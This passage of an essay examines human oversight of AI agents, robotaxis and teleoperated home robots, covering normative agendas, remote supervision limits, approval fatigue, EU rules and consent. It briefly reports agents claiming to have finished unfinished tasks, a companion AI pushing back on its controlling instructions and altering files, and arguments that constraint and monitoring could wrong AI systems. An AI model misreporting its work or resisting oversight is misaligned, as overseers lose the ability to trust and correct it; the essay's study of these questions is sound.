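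In one example, an agent forwards unpublished manuscripts to people who write to the researcher it works for. Each time there is a good reason, because the person asked for the manuscript, it is relevant, and they are in principle a fellow researcher. After half a dozen such messages, confidential work is circulating far more widely than her duty of confidentiality allows, yet she could read any one of the messages without noticing anything wrong.

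Reasonable steps can add up to an unreasonable risk. She might accept a 5% chance that one valued colleague would pass a manuscript on. If she sent it to six people, each with an independent 5% chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 26%.

The agent also declines meetings when her calendar is full. Students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have taken the available times. By the end of the week the agent has turned away a disproportionate number of students, even though supervising them is one of her main commitments.

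Baum and colleagues explain both failures by distinguishing proximal reasons, which bear on the next action, from distal reasons, the longer-term plans, duties and values behind it. A car may brake and change lanes perfectly but still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. In the terms of meaningful human control, the agent likewise tracked her proximal reasons, by responding to each request, but not her distal ones, which were her commitments to confidentiality and teaching.

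Their remedy is a "normative agenda", written terms that the user sets before the agent starts and revises based on what the agent does. An agenda has four kinds of content, which could apply to the manuscripts as follows.

| Content | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should achieve, and which aim comes first | Answer scientific questions quickly, but put confidentiality before speed |
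| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may and may not do | Send unpublished work only to named collaborators |
| Considerations | Values and duties that guide cases the rules do not cover | Co-authors have an interest in when their results become public |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must ask a person | Ask before sending the same manuscript to a second person |

The agent then works within these terms without asking about each message. The group leader periodically reviews the agent's record and changes the agenda if necessary. She does not have to foresee everything, since she may discover from the first review that she cares more about confidentiality than she wrote down, or more than her university requires.

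Writing an agenda does not ensure that the agent will follow it. Baum and colleagues would combine training, restrictions inside the agent's software and limits outside it. For example, the email program could block the agent from attaching a manuscript to a message for anyone not on the list. This is more reliable than instructing the agent, because the underlying model may misinterpret the instruction or fail to follow it.

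The group leader must also be able to understand the records, and her changes must take effect without retraining the whole model. The paper cites a live test in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so she should rely on the email program's own log where she can. Baum and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk agent cannot meet the conditions for this kind of oversight, people should postpone using it.

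Anticipatory oversight is a convincing answer to the problem of the manuscripts, but it takes time and attention. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a user without support will fail at it, and that written agendas and regular reviews can create an illusion of control. Reviews can also intrude on the people who wrote to her. She could reduce the intrusion by starting with weekly counts of manuscripts sent and meetings declined, by type of correspondent. These counts would have revealed both problems without her opening any emails.

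The agenda belongs to the group leader, but it also affects the students and co-authors. On this account, they may demand an explanation from her, and she owes them one even if she is not to blame. A student who does not know that an agent declined the meeting can make little use of that right, so the agent should identify itself in its messages and explain how to reach the group leader.

### Go on, stop or turn back

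An agenda can rank one person's aims, but a driverless car may receive conflicting commands from several people. A robotaxi might be climbing a steep road towards a passenger's home while a wildfire burns further up. The passenger tells the car to keep going because her father is at the house. The operator has received a brake warning and tells it to stop. The police have closed the road ahead and tell it to turn back, which would mean driving downhill.

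The tracking condition does not resolve this conflict, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system must track. They suggest that a driverless car should always obey the traffic rules set by public authorities, but perhaps not a driver's interpretation of those rules. The German commission puts human life before property and animals, and says that those who create a risk on the road must not sacrifice uninvolved people. None of its 20 rules ranks the commands of passengers, operators and police.

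One possible rule gives priority to the person at greatest risk. This works best when that person knows the danger and will bear the consequences. For example, a passenger having a severe allergic reaction may need to reach a hospital just beyond a street that the police have closed because of a burst water pipe. The rule fails on the hill road because the passenger's father is also in danger but cannot give the car a command, and firefighters might have to risk their lives to rescue her.

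Another rule is to follow the safest command. This works best when the car has a brake fault on an otherwise clear road. Only the operator knows about the fault, but the passenger and the police would presumably also choose to stop if they knew. The rule is harder to apply when each party knows about a different danger. The table gives invented figures for the chance of a serious injury on the hill road.

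| Command | Risk from the fire | Risk from the brakes | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on | 8% | 3% | 11% |
| Stop | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Turn back | 0% | 4% | 4% |

The police know only about the fire, so turning back looks safest to them. The operator knows only about the brakes and prefers to stop. Stopping is the safest command, but if smoke raised the fire risk of stopping to 5%, turning back would be safer. Neither party could work this out alone, so the rule depends on their sharing information very quickly.

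Always choosing the safest command can leave people with no real choice, even when the information is complete. An adult may want to visit a dying friend on an icy evening, although staying at home would be safer. If the extra danger to others is small, the passenger should decide.

A third rule puts the public authority first. It works best when officials must coordinate many vehicles, for example to clear a street for ambulances, or when the police know about a gunman ahead. Officials also answer to courts and voters in a way that a company's operator does not. But the rule fails if the command is false, mistaken or abusive. A person posing as a police officer could turn a car back towards someone the passenger is trying to escape. A real officer could turn back cars carrying people to a lawful protest.

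The decision would be better divided by subject, because the operator knows the condition of the car, the police know about the road, and the passenger knows why the journey matters. The operator could veto any movement that the car cannot make safely, and a verified emergency order could close a road. The passenger would choose among the remaining options.

On the hill road, the car would stop at the nearest safe place below the closure, and the operator would tell the police about the brakes. The passenger would not get what she first asked for, but she would still have a say in what happened next. She could ask for another vehicle to take her back down, or ask the police to check on her father.

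This division can also fail. If smoke reached the stopped car, the road closure and the operator's veto might rule out every safe option. Someone would then have to compare the remaining dangers, and should be willing to lose the car to save the passenger. The operator is probably best placed to do this because they can speak to both the passenger and the police.

The passenger should be told which command the car is following and who gave it. The commission's rule 16 already requires something similar for cars that still have a driver. It must always be clear whether the driver or the system is responsible for control, and a record of how responsibility was divided must be stored. This is even more important when a car takes commands from three parties.

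### Does the machine have claims of its own?

None of these rules gives any weight to the machine, but some users already do. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten people who had built or modified AI companions, systems that people treat as friends or partners. These companions could remember past exchanges, and some could send messages or use other software without a new request.

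Several participants limited their oversight out of respect. One worked hard to connect her companion to email so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Another kept a file for what she regarded as her companion's desires, and rarely interfered with its diaries. A third deleted much of the text that told her companion how to behave after it strongly suggested the text was too controlling.

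They did not do this because they misunderstood the technology. The woman who set up the email account had also programmed her companion to start up at set times. Once, after starting up, it searched the website of a school she had mentioned regretting not attending. She said she had programmed the start but the companion had decided what to do next. Another participant said she knew AI was not conscious, even though her companion felt more like a conscious being.

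The woman who left the diaries alone still asked her companion to delete and revise a forum post that had disclosed her occupation. Another participant restricted her companion to read-only access after it changed files on her computer. Feng and colleagues recommend "protective visibility", which means that users need not read everything an agent writes for itself, but should always be able to inspect and correct its records about them and any actions that affect other people. The emails to pen pals are among those actions because real people received them.

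The study cannot show how common this attitude is, because all ten participants were women recruited through one social media platform, and nearly all described their companions as romantic partners. Feng and colleagues also inspected 12 open-source projects and found that program code enforced some limits, while others depended on the model following an instruction. Users cannot tell from a conversation which limits the code enforces, so someone who stops checking, out of respect, may be relying on one that it does not enforce.

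The interviews are evidence of how people feel about their companions, but not of whether the companions have interests. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) consider what would follow if AI systems did have interests. They argue that there is a moderately strong tension between AI safety, which aims to protect people and animals, and AI welfare, which concerns what is good for the systems themselves. Constraint, deception and surveillance are ordinary safety measures for software, but would raise serious ethical questions if applied to humans. Long, Sebo and Sims recommend looking for measures that serve both aims, and preparing for the conflicts that remain. Adrià Moret similarly argues in *AI Welfare Risks* that restricting the behaviour of near-future systems could harm them if they have welfare.

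The main reply is that present evidence for machine interests is weak. The mainstream academic view is still that today's systems are unlikely to be beings for whom life can go well or badly. A companion's request for privacy is poor evidence to the contrary, because developers train language models on human writing, which is full of such requests, and users often give companions a personality that encourages them. Long, Sebo and Sims could accept this and still argue for precautions, since weak evidence does not rule out machine interests.

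The size of that chance matters when deciding whether to monitor or stop an agent. At present it is too small to outweigh a serious risk to an identifiable person's privacy or safety, but it may justify precautions that have almost no downside. For example, a provider that stops an agent can usually keep its memory and settings so that someone could restart it later. Delaying the stop has a much greater downside, because nobody can recall a confidential manuscript that the agent sends in the meantime.

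## Whether remote supervisors can exercise real control

A stop command protects a manuscript or a pedestrian only if someone sends it in time. Supervisors need information, time, understanding, authority and attention for an override to count as control. The table shows what each of these makes possible and what commonly undermines it.

| Condition | What it makes possible | What undermines it |
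|---|---|---|
| Information | Seeing the facts on which the decision depends | A narrow camera view, or a log too long to read |
| Time | Acting before the harm happens | Delay on the connection, or a queue of requests |
| Understanding | Knowing what the machine is doing and how it might fail | Too many machines per person, or skills that fade from disuse |
| Authority | Making the machine stop or change course | Software that can reject the command, or a manager who penalises stops |
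| Attention | Noticing that a decision is needed | Long quiet periods, or constant requests for approval |

These problems make each other worse. Delay leaves a supervisor with less time to act and an out-of-date picture of the scene. A narrow view may hide the cyclist a car has stopped for, so the supervisor misreads the stop. A supervisor who switches between many cars has to work out each situation afresh, and one who has watched for hours without incident may not look closely when something happens.

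*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives a similar list for AI agents and adds that the supervisor needs an independent basis for judgement. A supervisor who knows only what the machine reports can hardly tell when the report is wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking for approval after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

Remote assistance deliberately limits the supervisor's authority. A car that can reject a remote assistant's bad advice can also reject good advice, although in California the assistant must at least be able to stop the car.

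### Driving through a delay

Delay matters most when the distant person is driving. The driver sees the road late and the car receives the command late, so the two delays add up. Motional, one of seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned, reported delays of 300 milliseconds from the car to its staff and 80 milliseconds in the other direction, according to the senator's office. Those staff guide the car rather than drive it, but if someone drove over the same connection at 50 km/h, the car would travel about five metres during the combined delay, not counting the driver's reaction time.

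The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, whose staff may drive a car remotely, gave no figure for its delay. Its limit of 10 miles per hour reduces the danger, since a car at that speed travels less than two metres in 300 milliseconds.

A faster network would not remove the whole delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a road test over a 5G mobile connection in which the car usually responded quickly to steering commands but sometimes took up to 750 milliseconds, partly because of the steering system. The researchers considered the teleoperation system safe only below 20 km/h.

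The best data from real streets are in Hans and Adamy's *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025). They studied 25 trainees who drove cars remotely around Las Vegas for the company Vay, with a safety driver on board. In 14,292 km of driving, the safety drivers intervened 183 times because of a trainee's error, about once every 78 km. Trainees made the most errors, such as braking late for traffic signs, in their first 200 km and improved with practice.

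Hans works for Vay, and the conditions were easy, with daylight, no rain, and speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. The count also leaves out technical failures. But the drivers were learners, and a takeover doesn't mean there would have been a crash. The study shows that remote driving is a skill that takes practice. This is a problem for companies that plan to use it only in rare emergencies, because their staff would have to practise regularly to drive well when one occurred.

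A remote driver also cannot feel the car brake or turn. Vay's drivers get three screens, road noise through headphones and a display of the forces on the car. Touch signals might work better. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that touch signals, alone or combined with visual ones, improved participants' self-rated awareness without adding to their workload as they monitored ground and air vehicles for hazards. But people who feel better informed may not make better decisions.

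Supervisors should at least know how bad the connection is. *Operating in the Unknown* (2025) reports that when researchers changed the delay in a simulator without warning, the participants who noticed seemed more frustrated but still performed well enough. A simple remedy is to show the current delay on the screen, as Vay does for its drivers.

### How many cars one person can watch

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from two to 12, partly because most studies mixed watching the vehicles with helping them. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, separated the two. They asked 24 people to watch three, five, seven or nine simulated cars driving around Coventry, England, and to pass any car that needed help to another operator. Participants were most aware of what was happening when they watched five cars, and monitored best with five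 to seven. They could cope with nine for a short time.

Remote supervisors who had only three cars to watch tended to micromanage and called for help that the cars did not need. Closer supervision can therefore be more intrusive without being safer, since each unnecessary intervention may interrupt someone's journey.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) further analyses the experiment to examine why people intervened. A coloured border normally turned amber when a car had stood still for 10 seconds. People intervened more often without this alert, whether or not the car needed help, although the researchers had expected them to miss problems. Bogg and Birrell suggest that the alert reassured people that the car was aware of its own situation. That reassurance has a drawback, because the alert also reduced interventions in situations designed to prompt them.

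The car's text messages about itself had an even greater effect. Participants helped 92% of the time when the message requested help, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. This is efficient if the car's assessment is right, but a supervisor with this habit adds little protection if the car fails without detecting the failure.

More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Some participants suggested video from inside the car so that they could see what was taking so long. Others suggested more messages, which under the necessity test should be tried before video. A message that a door is open and a passenger is still getting out would explain the delay to the supervisor without showing the passenger.

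Each trial lasted only 15 minutes, and each car presented a possible problem about once every 10 minutes. Someone watching five cars therefore faced one about every two minutes and had little time to get bored. Real supervisors may wait much longer between problems. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes a well-established pattern in which people detect fewer signals and react more slowly the longer they keep watch. People who rarely need to act may also struggle to understand a fault and choose the right response, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. The finding of five to seven cars is therefore a reasonable starting point for short, busy periods, but not for long shifts with few problems.

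### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo avoids the problem of long watches by having its assistants answer requests instead of following particular cars. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 exposed a weakness in that arrangement. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

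Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and so many requests came in at about the same time that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

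Two months later, in a letter that Senator Markey released together with Aurora's (2026), Waymo told him that an assistant's advice reaches the car within seconds on average, and that the car resolves most requests before anyone answers. It also said the typical one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. These figures may be accurate for an ordinary day, but averages are a poor guide to response times when hundreds of cars request help with the same problem at once.

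If 1,000 cars requested help from Waymo's 70 or so remote assistants at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about seven minutes. A quarter-second connection delay would hardly matter by comparison. The actual wait could be longer, because Waymo sends each request only to assistants with the right certification.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was small. After the power cut, it gave its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised to improve its emergency procedures. In effect, it dealt with a shortage of human supervision partly by making its cars rely on it less. This is defensible for dark traffic lights, because the cars are already programmed with the rule and a human check does not protect anyone if it comes too late. It will not help in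 an emergency that involves a problem Waymo did not foresee.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, described a more general safeguard in its letter. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. A regulator could require every company to do this and to report its longest waits as well as its average wait. Outsiders cannot currently check whether staffing is adequate, because all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their staff intervene, and Waymo also withheld its staff-to-vehicle ratios as confidential.

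### Approval fatigue and AI agents

People who use AI agents often have to supervise them while doing their own work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this weakens their ability to supervise. An agent produces plans, explanations and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. As they do less of the underlying work themselves, they also lose the skill to recognise mistakes.

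Mitchell and colleagues fear that training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a tired user who approves a confident summary teaches the system to produce more confident summaries. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

The evidence for this argument varies in strength. Research on automation has documented complacency and loss of skill for decades, and software developers report similar experiences with AI agents. A study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI is much weaker evidence about supervision. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

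Critics might reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it works. The difference is real, but it does not show that people can't learn. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that worked with a person outperformed fully autonomous ones, so human involvement can still be useful.

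In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the person. The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered a harmful or mistaken action than whether they corrected it once it was visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer such actions, but did not improve people's success at intervening to the same extent.

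Planning with an agent is therefore worthwhile, but it does not make the user good at stopping the agent when something goes wrong. A person who approves the plan "pay the supplier" has not checked the account number that the agent will enter. Chen and colleagues also found that intervention depended on whether people could recognise a risky moment as one that needed their judgement. An agent that asks the same generic question before opening a web page and before sending money makes those moments harder to recognise.

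Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to keep people engaged. Users could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review related actions together instead of one at a time. The software could also ask users what assumption their approval depends on. These steps take effort, and early evidence suggests people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI. It makes sense to save such questions for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse.

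### The supervisor who takes the blame

A supervisor who is easy to blame when supervision fails is in a "moral crumple zone", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The legal scholar Melanie Fink similarly uses "liability sponge" for a human overseer who bears legal responsibility without the means to prevent the harm.

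In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. US safety investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. The driver could have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber could have made such inattention less likely.

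Remote assistants usually have much less control than that driver had. Waymo told Senator Markey that when an assistant makes a mistake, the company immediately withdraws their certification and requires more training before they return. This is a reasonable precaution, but it deals only with the assistant who made the mistake. Aurora says that it also investigates why an error happened and changes its software or procedures where appropriate, which is more likely to help the next assistant in the same situation.

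The five conditions offer a way to divide responsibility between the supervisor and the company. A supervisor who ignored an obvious danger despite having a clear picture, enough time and a working stop command should be responsible for the result. If the company gave the supervisor too many cars, a misleading alarm or a 12-hour shift, it should be responsible for the consequences of those choices, even if the supervisor clicked "approve".

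### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

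These requirements cover information, understanding and authority fairly well, but they set no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of machines per person. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but rarely address whether anyone can do it for every decision.

Article 14 also does not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in June 2026. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The Act largely leaves driverless cars to the EU's separate vehicle safety legislation.

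Many AI agents will fall outside Article 14 even then, because they do not count as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), but one that sorts a researcher's email probably is not. Nannini and colleagues found in April that the EU's AI Office had published no specific guidance on agents, and that a technical standard on human oversight was still in draft. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace.

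### Is it proportionate to monitor the supervisors?

Companies try to keep supervisors alert by monitoring them. According to the letters to Senator Markey, Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, and measures the accuracy and speed of the answers. Every three months it tests a random 45% of its assistants for drugs and alcohol. If each selection is independent, about 91% of assistants will be tested at least once a year. Tesla uses software to detect inattention, and may dismiss a remote operator for working while drowsy. Aurora restricts irrelevant conversation and personal devices in the workspace.

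Monitoring supervisors is a legitimate way to try to protect people from a drunk or sleeping supervisor, but it is less clear that monitoring attention achieves this. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of ways to model and predict controllers' lapses of attention, finds that deciding how to respond to a lapse is harder than detecting it. Choosing a response requires evidence about which one improves safety without disrupting the work. Software that detects a tired operator is useful if a colleague can take over at once, but it does little for passengers if it only records the fatigue in the operator's file.

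Companies should try milder ways to reduce fatigue before they monitor workers' eyes. An employer that schedules 12-hour shifts, as Aurora does, should first consider shorter ones. California's new rules limit remote drivers of heavy lorries to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period but set no such limit for remote drivers of other vehicles, according to the California Assembly. Taxi drivers in the state must take a long break after 12 hours of driving.

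A company can also test the work instead of the worker's body, by planting known errors among real requests and checking whether supervisors catch them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also acknowledge that measuring supervisors is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may change how they work to score well. Supervisors who know that slow answers count against them, for example, have a reason not to double-check.

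Recording what a supervisor does to a car is probably proportionate, because the decision affects other people and the record can protect the supervisor from unfair blame. Continuously monitoring a supervisor's face is much harder to justify. It may be proportionate for someone steering a moving car, where a few seconds of inattention could kill, if a colleague or the car can take over. It is excessive for an assistant waiting for the next question about a road closure. The company can use total response times across all staff to decide how many people to employ, without ranking individuals.

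Workers also need to be able to admit that they are tired. Aurora forbids retaliation against those who report fatigue, and Tesla says its operators can stop if they report symptoms. The threat of dismissal for drowsiness undermines that promise, because an operator who is unsure how tired they are may keep quiet.

### Can control be shared?

One reply to these difficulties is that no single person needs to meet every condition all the time. The machine can make itself safe in an emergency, a person can check selected decisions, and reviewers can correct the arrangement later. Aurora's lorries work partly in this way. If a remote assistant doesn't respond, the lorry is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

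Software developers already spread their supervision over time. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use agents. These developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched some of its work live and reviewed the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly suggests that people are often most useful at decision points and when something unusual happens, though it acknowledges that nobody has established the right threshold, especially for someone supervising many agents.

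Dividing the work among the car, a remote supervisor and a later reviewer is the most promising approach, because each task can go to the one with enough time to do it. A car can brake within milliseconds, a supervisor can spend half a minute on an odd road closure, and a reviewer can spend a week finding out why 50 cars had trouble with the same closure. But each part can fail. Later review cannot help someone who has already been hurt, and in San Francisco, cars blocked streets by stopping to wait for confirmation.

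The parts also need to be independent of each other. Suppose a car's software misses 10 out of every 100 dangerous faults. A supervisor who watches the road separately and notices half of the missed faults would reduce the misses to five. A supervisor who acts only when the software asks would leave them at 10, even though the company could say it had two layers of protection. Bogg and Birrell's participants followed the car's messages so closely that the second case is a serious possibility.

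A company that relies on shared control should give supervisors evidence that does not come from the machine's own assessment, such as the raw camera picture or, for an AI agent, the bank's record of a payment. It should test the arrangement under a surge of requests. If it cannot staff a human check, it should either keep the machine out of situations that need one or accept responsibility for the results of letting the machine decide.

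## Whether consent makes remote access acceptable

A robotaxi company can stop a car without asking its passengers. Companies whose remote operators control robots in private homes normally ask the owner first, and rely on that permission to make the access acceptable. The permission has to justify a lot, because a remote operator can drive a robot around someone's space and handle the things in it, as Rueben and Smart (2016) point out in a survey of privacy and robots.

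### NEO and Tau

NEO, a humanoid robot from the Californian company 1X, costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). 1X promises only "basic autonomy" at first on its order page, *NEO*. If the robot does not know how to do a complex task, a 1X employee called an Expert can "remotely supervise its actions at scheduled times".

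The Expert does more than "supervise" the robot. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that the employee wears a virtual reality headset and operates the robot's body. The employee can both see and hear through the robot, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. 1X records the process so that the robot can learn from it, according to Open Forum's *The washingbot diaries*.

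According to *1X's NEO Home Robot Launches*, owners choose when a session takes place and must consent each time an Expert connects, and lights around the robot's ears signal the session. The Robot Report adds that owners can set "no go" zones and that NEO can blur people's faces, though Road to VR describes the blurring only as a possibility.

These controls are still largely promises, since few people outside 1X have been able to try them. In *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, 1X reported 10,000 orders in the five days after the launch, but said that its own staff would get the first robots off the line, for testing in homes. It planned to reach the first private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. No public confirmation of a customer delivery seems to have followed.

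Since July 2026, Tau Robotics staff have brought humanoid robots to strangers' homes in San Francisco for cleaning visits of about an hour. During each visit, a remote operator and the robot's software share control. In the summer, Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, said people still mostly directed where the robot vacuumed, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. By November, cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl said it could vacuum and mop without human help.

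Weinzierl was speaking to MIT Technology Review, whose reporter had booked a cleaning without at first saying they were a journalist. The robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. A second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). Tau had done only a couple of hundred cleanings by then, so little is still known about how customers react to being watched.

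Cameras on the robot's head and wrists film the whole visit, and customers cannot opt out. Tau has disabled the microphones, so the operator can speak to the customer but cannot hear a reply. The robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and customers can put other rooms or objects off limits. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* quotes Tau as saying that the operator receives these instructions before the visit. The protection therefore seems to depend on the operator remembering them, as it would with a human cleaner.

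### The argument from consent

The case for allowing such visits can be set out in six steps:

1. Adults may let other people into their homes and give up some privacy in return for help.
2. The owner knows what the operator will see and what the company will keep.
3. The owner could have refused, and can still withdraw permission later.
4. The owner's permission is enough for everyone the robot records.
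5. The permission covers everything the company does with the recordings.
6. The intrusion therefore wrongs nobody, and the company needs no further justification.

It is hard to object to people letting a stranger into their home. NeuroLogica Blog (2025) asks whether anyone really wants to let in "a random teleoperator", but many households already give a key to a cleaner they barely know, who is bound to notice the family's mess and medicines. The important differences are that a cleaner does not usually film the visit and that the family can see where the cleaner is looking.

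### Does the owner know what they are agreeing to?

Tau is unusually frank with its customers. It states on its website that there is "no separate, sanitized copy" of the video and that it trains its models on footage with unblurred faces. Customers who read this know what kind of recording Tau will keep, but they don't know what it will show. They might hide their bank statements but forget a hospital letter on the fridge. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the cameras could capture receipts and bills.

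Customers may also underestimate how many people could see the video. One operator watches the live feed, but Tau's supervisors and support staff can view the footage after a complaint or fault, and its engineers and some contractors also have access. Tau shows the live feed only inside its own building, but people elsewhere can open saved video, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026).

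Acquisti, the MIT researcher whom Neuman interviewed about the San Mateo stop, doubts that robotaxi passengers know what they are agreeing to. Passengers usually accept a company's terms once, when they open an account, and may not think about the cabin camera again. 1X's promise to ask before every session is much better, because by then the owner knows which chore needs doing, what is lying on the table and who is visiting.

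Frequent requests for consent can defeat their purpose, as they do for people who supervise AI agents. An owner who gets ten requests a day from NEO will probably stop reading them. Scheduling helps because one considered approval can cover several chores over an hour.

A visible signal mainly helps people who did not approve the remote access. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics* warns that people may not know whether a robot is being controlled by a remote operator or by its own software. A light tells them only if they know what it means, and a visitor seeing NEO for the first time probably would not. A spoken announcement at the start of each session would be clearer.

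### Is refusing a real option?

In Rule 15, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving lets a vehicle's keeper and users decide about its data, but considers disclosure voluntary only if people have serious alternatives. The commission also calls for early action against practices that people come to accept simply because they are already established, and gives search engines and social networks as examples.

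Someone considering NEO has plenty of alternatives, including a human cleaner and an ordinary vacuum cleaner, but fewer good options once they have paid. Merritt reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a 2025 press test. If the robot a customer receives is not much better, an owner who refuses every remote session will have spent $20,000 on a machine that does very little. A renter is committed to paying almost $3,000 over the first six months.

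1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes privacy as a sliding scale, on which the robot works better the more data its owner gives up. He is honest about this tradeoff, and it is probably unavoidable for some tasks. But an owner who wants more privacy gets a worse robot for the same money. 1X could make refusal a serious option by listing the chores that NEO can do without an Expert and refunding customers who find those chores too few.

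Tau's customers risk less, since they buy one visit at a time. But they cannot buy a visit without the recording, and Tau openly attributes its price to the recording. Customers paid $30 an hour at first. By November, a visit by two robots cost $60 if booked weekly or $100 if booked once. Another company, Gatsby, said it had completed a fully autonomous cleaning in San Francisco for $150.

A discount for footage does not by itself make consent involuntary, because people may sell things they value. But customers cannot tell how much they are getting for the footage. The operator needs to see the kitchen to clean it but does not need Tau to keep the video afterwards, so Tau could also offer visits with a live view and no recording. The difference in price would show customers how much they get for the footage, and those who chose the recording would be making a much clearer choice.

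The people who most need help have the worst alternatives. Tau is considering home health care as a future use. A disabled person who cannot find a carer may accept cameras in the bathroom because the alternative is not washing. Their consent still matters, and a rule against accepting would leave them worse off. But their consent is weak evidence that the company's terms are fair, because they would have accepted almost any terms.

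### Children, guests and carers

Economists call a cost to someone outside a deal an externality. Eleshin, Iradukunda and colleagues apply the idea to robots, which they describe as a "third eye". In a home, a robot may record a visiting friend who doesn't benefit from the kitchen it cleans for the owner.

Parents may make many decisions for their children, including who looks after them, so they may also let an operator vacuum while a child plays nearby, if the robot is physically safe. (Goldberg would not want one near a child, because it is heavy and can thrash about when it tries to get up after a fall.) Recording the child is harder to justify. Under Tau's terms, the company receives a perpetual licence to the footage, which continues after the customer closes the account. A parent who consents to an hour's cleaning therefore also consents, on the child's behalf, to the company keeping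 that licence after the child has grown up.

Guests can object to a remote visit only if someone tells them about it. Tau requires an adult to be at home throughout, and anyone present can stop the visit. This is a good rule, similar to one that American courts apply to the police. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), the Supreme Court held that when one occupant agrees to a search of a shared home and another who is present refuses, the police may not rely on the first occupant's consent to search it. Tau's rule is wider because it also covers guests. But Tau need not refund the customer when someone stops a visit, and few guests want to cost their host money by objecting to a camera.

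Carers and cleaners are in a weaker position because they depend on the household for their pay. They may lose their jobs if they object to the robot, so their silence is poor evidence of agreement. The household should tell them about the remote access before they accept the work, and schedule remote sessions outside their hours where possible.

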